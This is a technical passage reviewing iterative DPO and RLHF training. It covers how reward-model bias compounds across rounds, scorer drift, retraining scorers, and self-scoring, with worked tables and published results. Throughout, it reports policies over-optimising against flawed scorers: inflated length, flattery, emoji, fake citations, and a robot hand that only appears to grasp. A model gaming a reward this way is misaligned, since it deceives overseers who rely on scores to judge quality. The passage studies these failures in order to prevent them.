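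A scoring error of only λ ln 2, or 0.07 points at λ = 0.1, is enough to double the odds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer with a 0.07-point advantage wins 51.7% of comparisons against an equally good one, when it should win 50%. A test of the scorer's accuracy on a few hundred pairs would not detect a bias this small.

Monitoring KL against the latest reference would not reveal the problem either. In this example, each round moves the policy at most 0.06 nats from the previous round's policy, and the five readings add up to 0.24 nats, but the divergence from the starting model is 1.29 nats.

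A fixed reference protects DPO less than the 18% figure suggests. That figure holds for an exact optimum, which DPO has only if the preference labels follow Bradley-Terry proportions, so that the lower-scoring answer sometimes wins. If the higher-scoring answer always wins, the DPO loss has no finite optimum, and further rounds can keep pushing the policy towards the feature even with the reference fixed.

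Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, directly tested whether bias compounds over repeated rounds. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a trait, such as superstitious optimism about luck, and ran repeated cycles of DPO. In each cycle, they treated the latest model's answers as better than the initial model's, regardless of content. They used no scorer, but this fixed preference acted as a constant bias.

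When each cycle started from the previous model and also used it as the reference, a mystical, effusive tone and optimism about luck both grew over the cycles, in some runs to an extreme. When each cycle started from the initial model, traits grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and they stopped growing after the second cycle. The starting point and the reference changed together, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The runs were also small, and a language-model judge measured each trait with only 12 questions. Wolf and colleagues, who retrained the scorer every round, also found restarting from the base policy robust, although it limited how far the policy could be optimised.

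Roe and colleagues' judge also graded coherence, and those grades stayed fairly high while the traits grew. But average sentence length had fallen sharply by the fourth cycle, as the answers broke up into short, repetitive statements.

### Answer length, round by round

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) show a bias growing in an ordinary training pipeline. They ran three rounds of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter chat model, resetting the reference to the latest policy each round. The first round used an existing dataset of answers ranked by GPT-4. In the other two, a fixed 34-billion-parameter reward model ranked pairs of new answers from the policy.

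On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 questions, the starting model's answers had an average length of 1,376, which rose to 2,058 after round 1 and about 5,600 after round 3. GPT-4's answers averaged about 2,000. Length grew by a factor of 1.5 in the first round and by an average factor of 1.65 in each of the next two, with no sign of levelling off. The longest answers contained meaningless repetition and overcomplicated reasoning. The reward model may not be the only cause, since DPO tends to make answers longer anyway.

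The benchmarks disagreed about whether the later rounds had helped:

| Measure | Starting model | DPO on the first batch only | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 12.4% | 30.4% | 57.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate corrected for length | 17.7% | 29.6% | 45.5% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 13.0% | 22.1% | 18.1% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 6.59 | 6.50 | 6.41 |

Correcting for length lowers the final AlpacaEval result by 12 points, but it is still much higher than after the first batch. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the model did worse after three rounds than after DPO on the first batch. A team that used only AlpacaEval would probably have run a fourth round, while one that used only Arena-Hard would have kept the earlier model.

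*AIPO* (2024) also reports that training in rounds improved performance further but made the policy exploit length more. Length is easy to measure, so researchers notice it. A scorer can have other biases that nobody is measuring, and they compound in the same way.

Controlling length did not prevent every decline. In a second series of runs, Liu and colleagues added a length penalty from round 2, which kept answer length close to 2,000. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, still fell from 73.7% after round 1 to 65.8% after round 3. The scorer could have caused this decline too, or the penalty may have cut useful reasoning short.

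### When updating the reference helps

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) present good evidence to the contrary in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. They found that updating the reference model during DPO reduced over-optimisation. Their method, trust-region DPO (TR-DPO), either copies the policy into the reference at fixed intervals or moves the reference partway towards the policy after every step.

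"Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment" trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data and used GPT-4 to compare answers to 500 test prompts. Replacing the reference model with the current policy every 512 steps won against ordinary DPO on 41.8% of prompts and lost on 34.2%, with the rest tied. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the versions with an updated reference scored higher on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness, and they kept improving at divergences where ordinary DPO was already getting worse. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, updating the reference gave a length-corrected win rate of 27.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.2% for ordinary DPO.

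Unlike methods that score new answers each round, TR-DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, so the policy can't produce a new kind of bad answer, get a high score for it and then learn to produce more. Over-optimisation here comes mainly from DPO moving probability to answers that are not in the data.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest why updating the reference model helps when both the chosen and the rejected answer are losing probability to other answers. The loss flattens as the gap between the two answers widens, relative to the reference, so the remaining gradient may be too weak to reverse the decline. Copying the policy into the reference resets the gap to zero and makes the loss steep again. For models that handle both images and text, *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) makes the related argument that DPO's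 gradients can vanish late in training if a fixed reference gives the preferred answers a tiny probability.

The results also fit the view that the effects of resets accumulate. The versions with an updated reference performed best at larger distances from the starting model, and updating too often hurt performance. Copying the policy into the reference every 64 steps lost to ordinary DPO by 29.6% to 51.0%. On a summarisation task, moving the reference 80% of the way towards the policy after every step lost by 19.0% to 75.4%.

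Gao and colleagues did optimise against a fixed scorer, so their observation is harder to dismiss. They found that PPO's built-in penalty for moving too far from a recent version of the policy seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model, but they did not know why.

The danger therefore comes from resetting the reference while leaving λ unchanged, which strengthens the total push with every round. A moving reference isn't harmful in itself. A team that plans k rounds with resets can compensate by multiplying λ by k. Five rounds at λ = 0.5 have the same exact optimum as one round at λ = 0.1, so the feature that started at 10% would end at 18%, rather than the 78% it would reach after five rounds at λ = 0.1. As Shu and colleagues point out, several moderate steps can reach the same policy as one aggressive step, with new answers sampled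 between steps. Raising λ limits the target of the optimisation, but a DPO run that always prefers the higher-scoring answer can still overshoot that target.

### Answers drift to where the scorer is wrong

Besides repeating the same error in every round, a fixed scorer can become less accurate from one round to the next because the answers it has to rank change.

Suppose a starting model gives three kinds of answer. Poor answers make up 60% and score 0. Good answers make up 39% and score 1. The remaining 1% are no better than the poor ones but score 2 because they have a feature the scorer wrongly rewards, such as citations to sources that don't exist. The reference resets each round, and λ is set so that each extra point of score doubles an answer's odds. The last column shows how often the scorer ranks a good answer above one that isn't good.

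| After round | Good | Poor | Over-scored | Average training score | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 60% | 1% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 1 | 55% | 42% | 3% | 0.61 | 94% |
| 2 | 67% | 26% | 7% | 0.81 | 79% |
| 3 | 72% | 14% | 15% | 1.01 | 48% |
| 4 | 66% | 6% | 27% | 1.21 | 19% |
| 5 | 54% | 3% | 44% | 1.41 | 6% |
| 6 | 38% | 1% | 62% | 1.61 | 1% |

At the start, the scorer ranks 98% of these pairs correctly. For three rounds, training against it mostly replaces poor answers with good ones. Once few poor answers remain, the main difference left for it to score is the one it gets wrong, so good answers start to disappear. By round 6 there are slightly fewer good answers than at the start. The training score doesn't show this decline, because it rises by about 0.2 in every round.

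Along this path, as Shu and colleagues note, the average training score rises at a rate equal to the variance of the scores among the current policy's answers, which can't be negative. Average true quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and score. More optimisation therefore improves quality as long as the current policy's better answers tend to score higher, and reduces it once they tend to score lower. In the example, the covariance turns negative just before the end of round 3. Because the effect of further optimisation depends on how well the scorer ranks the latest policy's answers, a test on the starting model's answers becomes less informative with each round.

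*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why even unlimited labels on answers from the old policy may not help. A reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly learns the best approximation for the answers in its training data. Once the policy has changed, that approximation is generally no longer the best one for the answers it now produces.

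Waiting also makes the errors harder to correct. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), reward-model errors can accumulate and become difficult to fix with feedback once the policy stops producing diverse alternatives. After a few more rounds in the example, almost every answer would be over-scored. Labellers would then rarely compare a good answer with a bad one, so their choices would be of little use for training a new scorer to tell the two apart.

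Drift does not always make a scorer unreliable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes training Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps against a language-model judge adjusted so that its stated probabilities matched how often answers were correct. An answer key hidden from the judge gave the true accuracy of all 25,600 sampled answers. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, so training did not inflate it. But the run was short, and it used only answers that a key could mark right or wrong. In 57% of the groups of eight answers used for training, the answers were all right or all wrong, so those groups gave the policy almost nothing to learn from. A longer run on open-ended requests would be a harder test.

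### Random errors partly cancel, but shared bias does not

A constant bias that pushes the policy by b each round has pushed it by kb after k rounds. Independent random errors of typical size s largely cancel, adding up to only about s√k in an unpredictable direction. For example, a bias that doubles a feature's odds each round multiplies them by 32 over five rounds, while random errors that double or halve the odds with equal probability each round typically change them by a factor of about 4.7 in either direction.

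*TPMM-DPO* includes an experiment that can test this, although it needs careful reading. Its baseline is ordinary iterative DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, with the reference model reset each round. Before each round, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in each pair with probability p. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the policy's answers to those of the supervised model from which training started. The net signal is the share of labels left intact minus the share flipped.

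| Flip probability p | Net signal | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

Flipping 70% of the labels (p = 0.7) reverses the training signal. Most pairs then train the model to prefer the worse answer, as consistently as most pairs train it to prefer the better one at p = 0.3. The steady fall from 49.2% to 42.8% at p = 0.7 therefore shows the effect of repeating the same bias each round, although the paper cites it as evidence that noise accumulates and grows over the rounds.

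In the row at p = 0.5, the labels are pure noise, and the win rate fell by 1.6 points over three rounds. That is hardly distinguishable from no change, since each win rate is measured on 1,000 test prompts and has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Three rounds of mostly wrong labels, by contrast, did the policy a good deal of harm.

The effect of moderate noise is less clear. At p = 0.1 and p = 0.3, the win rate rose in round 2 and then fell by about two points in round 3, whereas with clean labels it kept rising. A dip of that size means little by itself. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, one method's AlpacaEval scores fell in round 2 and recovered in round 3, even though each figure was an average of three training runs. At p = 0.1, however, the win rate on prompts from a different dataset also fell, from 57.4% to 51.1%, as did a length-controlled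 win rate against GPT-4.1-nano's own answers, from 28.7% to 23.4%.

This decline looks more like unstable training than over-optimisation, the explanation given in the paper. The paper's gold-standard reward model, UltraRM-13B, also labels new answers between rounds, so its score is a training score. That score fell too, from 0.621 after round 2 to 0.589 after round 3, whereas over-optimisation would have raised it.

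The reassuring result for random labels also depends on each round having new errors. A fixed reward model repeats the random errors it learned from its original labels, so over many rounds they compound like any other bias.

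## Retraining the scorer between rounds

A fixed scorer fails because the policy's answers become less like those in the scorer's training data. The natural remedy is to label some of the policy's new answers after each round and retrain the scorer before the next one. This requires more labels, but it should allow the policy to be optimised further before its answers get worse.

### What the gold-score curve predicts

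Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to estimate how much retraining helps. This estimate is a calculation, not an experimental finding. It applies only when every round uses fresh human labels and a new scorer, so it does not show that splitting training into rounds helps by itself.

Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds. Before each round, the scorer learns from labels on the current policy's answers. Every round then behaves like a first round of length d/k and adds

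$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\right)$$

to the gold score. Multiplying by k, and writing ln(d/k) as ln d − ln k, gives

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

With a single scorer, the same distance would give d(α − β ln d), so retraining over k rounds adds βd ln k. The α term is the same for any number of rounds. Gao and colleagues conclude that retraining reduces only the losses that occur when the policy leaves the range of the scorer's training data. It does not reduce the losses they attribute to α, such as those from selecting outputs whose noisy scores are high by luck.

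The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. With the earlier invented values (α = 1, β = 0.4, steps of 1.5), every round adds 1.26 standard deviations, however many came before it. The total gain is 3.77 after three rounds, compared with 1.79 for the fixed scorer, and 10.05 after eight, compared with 0.07.

The formula can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. It predicts that more rounds increase the gain even when the policy moves no further in total. At a fixed total distance of 4.5, the predicted gain is 3.77 with 3 rounds, 7.91 with 30 and 12.06 with 300. This happens because the curve has infinite slope at the starting model, and splitting the distance into shorter rounds repeats that steep section more often. Gao and colleagues say that the result can only hold up to some maximum number of rounds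 and that they expect the law to break down below some minimum distance. They left experiments with several rounds to future work.

There are other reasons to doubt that the coefficients stay constant. A better policy has less to gain, as Gao and colleagues found with their larger policy. Answers also become harder to score as they improve. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe an Anthropic assistant whose reward model was trained on several generations of answers. On test comparisons, the final reward model agreed with the labellers 74% of the time for answers mostly from the earliest models, 70% for answers picked by best-of-n, and 67% for answers from the policies trained with repeated feedback.

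The assumption about distance holds only when each round starts from the policy that the last round produced. In many recipes, each round restarts from the supervised model, so the policy has to cover the whole distance again.

The formula is more useful for comparing step sizes. In the example, a round of 1.5 gains 0.84 standard deviations per unit of distance, while a round of 4.5, which reaches the peak, gains only 0.40. Six short rounds and two long ones both cover a distance of 9, but the short ones gain 7.54 and the long ones 3.59. The short rounds require labellers to work on six batches instead of two. The exact figures are not very reliable, but stopping well short of the peak and relabelling probably gains more over the same distance.

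### A four-round test

Wolf and colleagues tested retraining the scorer over four rounds, each with 1,000 newly labelled instructions and 6,000 steps of PPO. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their scorers had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating human feedback. Every 300 steps, they measured the gold score on 2,000 instructions that neither the scorer nor the policy had trained on. They ran all but one of the setups with eight random seeds, and the other with four.

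The KL penalty was almost zero (λ = 0.0001), so the policy could move more than 200 nats from the supervised model. At about that distance, the gold score collapsed below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth, with policies that had restarted from the supervised model. The gap between the training score and the gold score also narrowed from round to round. Retraining clearly helped, but how much depended mainly on where the policy started, and also on which labels the scorer learned from and how the old scorers were used.

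Wolf and colleagues compared three sets of labels for retraining the scorer: the newest 1,000, a sample of 1,000 drawn equally from every round, and everything collected so far. Using all the labels worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and was already ahead in the second round. The mixed sample did slightly better than the newest labels alone. Ensuring that each instruction appeared only once in the sample made little difference.

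The improvement could come from having fresher labels or more of them, and these results help to separate the two explanations. The scorer trained only on the newest labels had no more data in round 4 than in round 1 but withstood optimisation much better, so fresh labels help by themselves. Pooling the labels beat an equal mixture drawn from the same rounds, so quantity helps too. This is unsurprising because each batch contains only half of the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' scorers needed to do much better than chance.

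The experiment did not include a scorer trained on 4,000 labels that all came from the supervised model's answers. Bai and colleagues made a similar comparison with models of 52 billion parameters. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models, and another on the same number split equally between early models, best-of-n sampling and policies trained with repeated feedback. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data reward model. A team with a fixed labelling budget should therefore collect labels over several rounds instead of collecting them all before training starts.

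Keeping the old scorers was less useful than keeping the old labels. Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of combining all the scorers so far: averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their weights into a single model. With 70-million-parameter scorers, none of these methods did much better than using the newest scorer alone. With 160-million-parameter scorers, using the average or lowest score came close to matching pooled labels by the fourth round.

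Coste and colleagues had much more success using the lowest of five scores, but their scorers were all trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the older scorers had never been trained on answers from the later policies, which may be why their scores added so little.

### Where the policy should start

Wolf and colleagues found that the largest risk came from the choice of starting policy for each round. Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust option. Continuing from the last policy was the worst, because a policy that had over-optimised in an early round often failed to recover. It over-optimised again in round 2, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds 3 and 4, despite a newly trained scorer each round. Wolf and colleagues also report that the last round beat the earlier ones for all methods,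 which doesn't fit this result. When labels were chosen the same way but each round restarted from the supervised model, the policy improved every round.

They attribute this to long optimisation reducing the variety of the policy's answers. PPO can only reinforce answers that the policy produces, so a better scorer helps little if the good answers have stopped appearing. The labels also become less informative, because the labeller has no basis for choosing between two nearly identical answers. Bai and colleagues had the same concern and partly addressed it by collecting comparisons from several snapshots at once, taken from different points in training and different rounds.

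Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each new round partway between the previous round's starting and final weights. Results improved steadily over the four rounds, and improved more with the larger scorer, but runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover. Neither this method nor continuing from the last policy performed as well as restarting.

If the policy restarts from the supervised model each round, only the labels and the scorer carry over, so the final policy is never more than one round of training away from that model. A fourth round requires more labels and computing time, but it can't add to the third round's drift from the supervised model. If it goes badly, the team still has the third policy and can use the new labels. But each round has to relearn everything the last policy did well, which, as Wolf and colleagues point out, limits how far the policy can improve.

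A team that continues training from the last policy needs a reliable held-out score before it starts the next round. It should also keep earlier checkpoints, because new labels may not be enough to repair a policy that is already over-optimised.

### How much carries over to larger models

The gains in this experiment flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every arrangement. This does not establish three as a general limit, because larger batches would probably move the plateau. With pooling, round 2 doubled the number of labels, but round 4 added only a third. If the attainable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as Aouad and colleagues found for best-of-n, going from 1,000 to 2,000 labels raises it by 4.9%, and going from 3,000 to 4,000 raises it by 1.8%. Successive rounds with equal batches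 should therefore add less and less, regardless of other factors.

The models were also tiny. Larger scorers generally withstand more optimisation, and the 160-million-parameter scorers consistently beat the smaller ones here. With a production scorer, the policy might therefore never collapse in the way that made recovery so difficult, particularly if the KL penalty were stronger. Wolf and colleagues suspect that, with larger scorers and more rounds, the compromise starting point could match restarting.

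Other features of the set-up make retraining look easier than it is. A single fixed gold model supplied every label, whereas human labellers disagree with each other. The answers were also short, limited to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

The ranking of the options is therefore more likely to carry over to other setups than the number of rounds. Results from much larger models support both pooling old and new labels and labelling fresh answers. The case for restarting is weaker because it depends on how badly the policies over-optimised.

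There is also no theoretical guarantee that repeated retraining converges. Wolf and colleagues connect it to performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the data they later have to predict. In this framework, a scorer is stable if it is still the best fit to the answers of the policy trained against it, so retraining would reproduce it. Repeated retraining converges on a stable scorer under certain conditions, including that a small change in the scorer causes only a small change in the policy's answers. PPO generally violates this condition, because a slight change in scores can make quite different answers optimal.

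### Retraining in practice

Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week. They collected comparisons on answers from the best current policies, mixed them with the existing data, and trained new reward models and a new policy. They did this because the reward model was poorly calibrated at high scores, where it had seen few examples, and the new policies produced more answers in that range. Crowdworkers' ratings of the policies rose considerably during training, but even with weekly retraining they did not match the reward models' predictions.

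Meta's six rounds on Llama 3 also pooled old and new annotations. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer series of 15 successive versions of a chat model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta began the work in January 2024, tested seven versions before the public launch that July and deployed eight afterwards. For each version, the team gathered new conversations and annotations, retrained the reward models on all the data so far, and trained a chat model with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The supervised stage starts from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Much of the progress therefore seems to carry over between versions through the data and the reward models.

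Nie and colleagues also tested each reward model on batches of comparisons that annotators made after its training. This is an unusually direct measure of how a scorer's accuracy changes over time. The table shows the percentage of comparisons on which the reward model agreed with the annotators, for conversations from existing logs.

| Reward model trained on data up to | Batch of 23 September 2024 | Batch of 18 October | Batch of 18 November | Batch of 29 December |
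|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each model was right about 72 to 75% of the time on batches up to its own date, but only 56 to 62% of the time on later ones. Guessing would give 50%. On later batches of conversations that annotators held live with the model, accuracy was only 50 to 55%. The September model was already as inaccurate on the October batch as on the December one, so the patterns it had learned largely stopped applying within a month.

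Part of this comes from changes to the prompts, the product and some of the annotators' questions, rather than to the policy. Still, a team that reuses last month's reward model for another round may be optimising against a model only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. In the table, retraining never lowered accuracy on an older batch by more than about one percentage point, which is another reason for pooling.

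Fresh prompts mattered as well as fresh labels. Nie and colleagues trained the same checkpoint twice, once on prompts from conversations with the latest version of the model and once on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a test on real users, the model trained on the more recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth (the amount of use among people who used it at all) and 1.6% more engagement breadth (how regularly people used it).

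### One bad version out of eight

CharacterFlywheel's main held-out metric was a week-long randomised comparison between users given the new version and users given the current one. Seven of the eight deployed versions raised engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth of engagement and 19.4% in depth.

Version 12 was the failure, with breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and depth down 2.9%. Yet the reward model trained on user conversations scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50 to 65%. A second reward model, trained on conversations from Meta's internal testing, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had over-optimised against the first reward model, even though they retrained it regularly.

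The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats 65% as the limit. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within that limit and raised engagement again. But the limit is based on a single failure, and a win rate also depends on how good the previous version was, so other teams shouldn't copy the number. They can more easily copy the general approach of taking a modest step each round and distrusting an unusually large improvement on one scorer that another does not confirm.

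Fifteen versions are good evidence that a long series is possible with new labels and a real-world test every time, but not that fifteen rounds are safe in general, because companies are more likely to publish a series that worked and engagement is a narrow measure of quality. By version 7, the model scored 50.5% on MATH, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for Meta's own Llama 3 70B chat model. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, it scored 66.6% compared with 86.0%. The engagement tests would not have detected these gaps. Most benchmark scores were fairly steady between versions 2 and 7, so the gaps look more like a result of specialising in social chat than damage that grew with every round.

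### Updating the scorer without new labels

When new labels are too slow or expensive to collect, a team can retrain the scorer on the old ones but give more weight to labelled answers that resemble the current policy's. Min, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search*, did this for Baidu's AI assistant, which offers users clickable suggestions for what to ask next. The policy was a 21-billion-parameter model that wrote the suggestions, and the scorer predicted whether users would click on them. The scorer was trained on 14 days of clicks on suggestions from the supervised model.

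After each round of DPO, they gave every logged list of suggestions Y for a prompt x the weight

$$w(Y) = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\pi_t(Y \mid x)}{\pi_0(Y \mid x)},\; 1-\epsilon,\; 1+\epsilon\right)$$

where π_t is the current policy and π_0 is the supervised model. Lists that the current policy is more likely to write than the supervised model count for more, and lists that it has become less likely to write count for less. The clipping keeps every weight between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so that a few lists can't dominate the training. For example, if a list has become three times as likely and ε is 0.2, its weight is 1.2 instead of 3.

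Over further rounds, the improvement in click-through rate over the supervised model rose from 63.05% to 70.50% with the reweighted click predictor, but only to 64.08% with the fixed one. Nearly all the benefit came in the first three rounds. On a second task, suggesting ways to refine a piece of writing, the improvement then fell from 30.72% to 30.11%.

This is the most direct comparison of a fixed and an updated scorer in a commercial system, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the figures come from real clicks or a click predictor. If they come from a predictor, part of the advantage could reflect the policy learning to raise predicted clicks without raising real ones.

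*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies similar weights to ordinary reward models. The method needed no new labels or samples, and it performed significantly better than standard RLHF on summarisation and chatbot data.

Reweighting helps a scorer that has to compromise between different kinds of answer, because it shifts the compromise towards the answers that now matter. But it can't add information that the old labels lack. If the supervised model never wrote a certain kind of suggestion, there are no clicks on it to reweight, and a scorer is most likely to be wrong about those suggestions. Reweighting could reasonably make one batch of labels last two or three rounds, but after that it is a poor substitute for new labels.

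### Errors that new labels leave in place

Even with plenty of new labels, a bias can take several rounds to disappear. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tracked one such bias over five rounds, using preference data in which the biased answers also tended to be better. As Wolf and colleagues recommend, the researchers pooled all the labels, retrained the reward model and restarted from the initial model. For each new batch, they sampled four answers to each of 2,560 prompts and had GPT-4.1 rank them.

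In rounds 2 and 3, the bias grew during training as it had in round 1, with the share of biased answers climbing towards 100%. It grew more slowly in round 4 and was largely under control in round 5, once the pooled data had become less biased. Because bias and quality were closely linked, suppressing the bias also reduced quality somewhat. A team that stopped after three rounds because its gains had flattened would have stopped before retraining visibly affected the bias.

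The new labels eventually helped in that case, but they do not help when the labellers themselves prefer the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues distinguish between a scorer that misjudges what labellers would choose and labellers whose choices don't match what people want. Their example of the second problem is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. More feedback from the same camera angle would have rewarded the same behaviour.

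Retraining can make a scorer reproduce labellers' biases more accurately. Suppose labellers slightly favour answers with an unnecessary closing summary. A scorer that predicts their choices perfectly will have the same effect as the biased fixed scorer in the earlier example, and the summaries will keep spreading if each round uses the previous round's model as its reference. Restarting each round from the supervised model, and using that model as the reference, stops the spread after the first round, but collecting more labels with the same bias won't reverse the first round's increase.

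Wolf and colleagues' experiment could not have revealed this problem, because the same gold model labelled the answers and measured their quality. Any answer the gold model prefers counts as better by definition. A company that uses the same annotators, with the same instructions, for training and evaluation is in a similar position.

Nie and colleagues found such a bias in real users, who tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore risked rewarding flattery. Newer thumbs-ups would have had the same bias, so the team used the predictions only to help choose examples for supervised fine-tuning, not in the reward for reinforcement learning.

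## When a language model does the scoring in every round

To avoid collecting human labels, many teams let a language model do all the scoring. Some use a separate judge that doesn't change between rounds, so it works like any other fixed scorer. Others let the policy score its own answers. Each round then trains the policy on its own labels, and the updated policy labels the answers for the next round. Its scoring could improve along with its answers, or training could reinforce its mistakes.

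A policy can score its own answers in two ways. Yuan and colleagues prompted the policy to grade them. The other way is to use the implicit reward from DPO training, λ ln(π/π_ref), which is high for answers that the policy gives more often than the reference model does. This reward can be calculated from the probabilities that the two models assign to an answer, without a grading prompt.

### How self-scoring feeds back

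Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the starting model gives each half the time. One round of DPO on human labels raises A to 60%. From then on, the policy scores its own answers.

If the reference resets every round, the implicit reward compares the latest policy π_t with the one before it. The exact optimum of the next round is then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}$$

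Each self-scored round repeats the change that the previous round made. The human-labelled round multiplied the odds of A by 1.5, so every later round multiplies them by 1.5 again. A fixed reward model with the same errors as the human-labelled round would have the same effect.

If the starting model instead remains the reference for both scoring and training, the optimum is the current policy, so further rounds change nothing.

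Some researchers use a simpler self-reward, the log-probability ln π_t of an answer under the current policy. With a reset reference, the optimum becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\lambda}$$

At λ = 1, each round squares the odds, so the odds in favour of the leading answer grow by a larger factor each time. The table shows the share of A under each rule.

| Self-reward and reference | After the human-labelled round | 1 self-scored round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
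|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward, starting model as reference | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Implicit reward, reference reset | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| Log-probability, reference reset, λ = 1 | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% | 99.8% |

In none of these cases does it matter whether A is the better answer.

The figures for the implicit reward assume that labels are sampled with Bradley-Terry probabilities. With the starting model as the reference and λ = 0.1, A is then preferred in 51% of comparisons, which is just enough to keep the policy's probability of A at 60%. If the higher-scoring answer is always labelled the winner instead, the policy moves further towards A only because a 51% preference is treated as a certainty.

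In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) attribute the failures of self-scoring to overconfident labelling. When two answers are about equally good, forcing the policy to pick a winner produces an unreliable label, and the next round trains the policy on that label as though it were correct.

They also prove that alternating between self-labelling and training converges, because each step lowers the loss. But the loss measures only how well the policy matches its own labels, and a policy can match them completely while giving bad answers.

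### Two successful rounds at 70 billion parameters

Yuan and colleagues reported the best-known positive result. Their 70-billion-parameter policy improved on their main measures in both rounds of preference optimisation, although it slipped on some others.

| Measure | After supervised fine-tuning | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
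| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Natural Questions, factual questions | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

GPT-4 judged both AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, and answers more than doubled in length, so part of the gain could come from a bias toward long answers. However, a small human evaluation also showed improvement. The researchers compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and later versions beat the supervised baseline by a larger margin than earlier ones did.

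The rise in judging accuracy is the more interesting result because the policy received no further judging examples after the supervised stage. Yuan and colleagues suggest that as a model gets better at following instructions, it also gets better at following the instruction to judge. But the rise is small, and with 541 test examples, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points if the examples are independent. Because the test used a fixed set of human-written answers, it also can't show whether the policy became better at ranking its own latest answers, which are the ones that matter for the next round.

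This experiment also had more outside help than the term "self-rewarding" suggests. The supervised stage included 1,630 examples of judging, filtered so that the scores agreed with human rankings. Before that training, the judge agreed with people only 65.1% of the time. During each DPO round, Claude 2, a model from another company, compared checkpoints every 200 steps on 253 validation prompts. Yuan and colleagues used the results to stop each round before it ran too long, though Claude 2 supplied no training labels.

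The judge's accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of its prompt. The supervised baseline agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time when told to award points one by one, but only 26.6% of the time when given descriptions of five quality levels and told to choose one. A team copying the method with another model or prompt should measure the judge's accuracy first.

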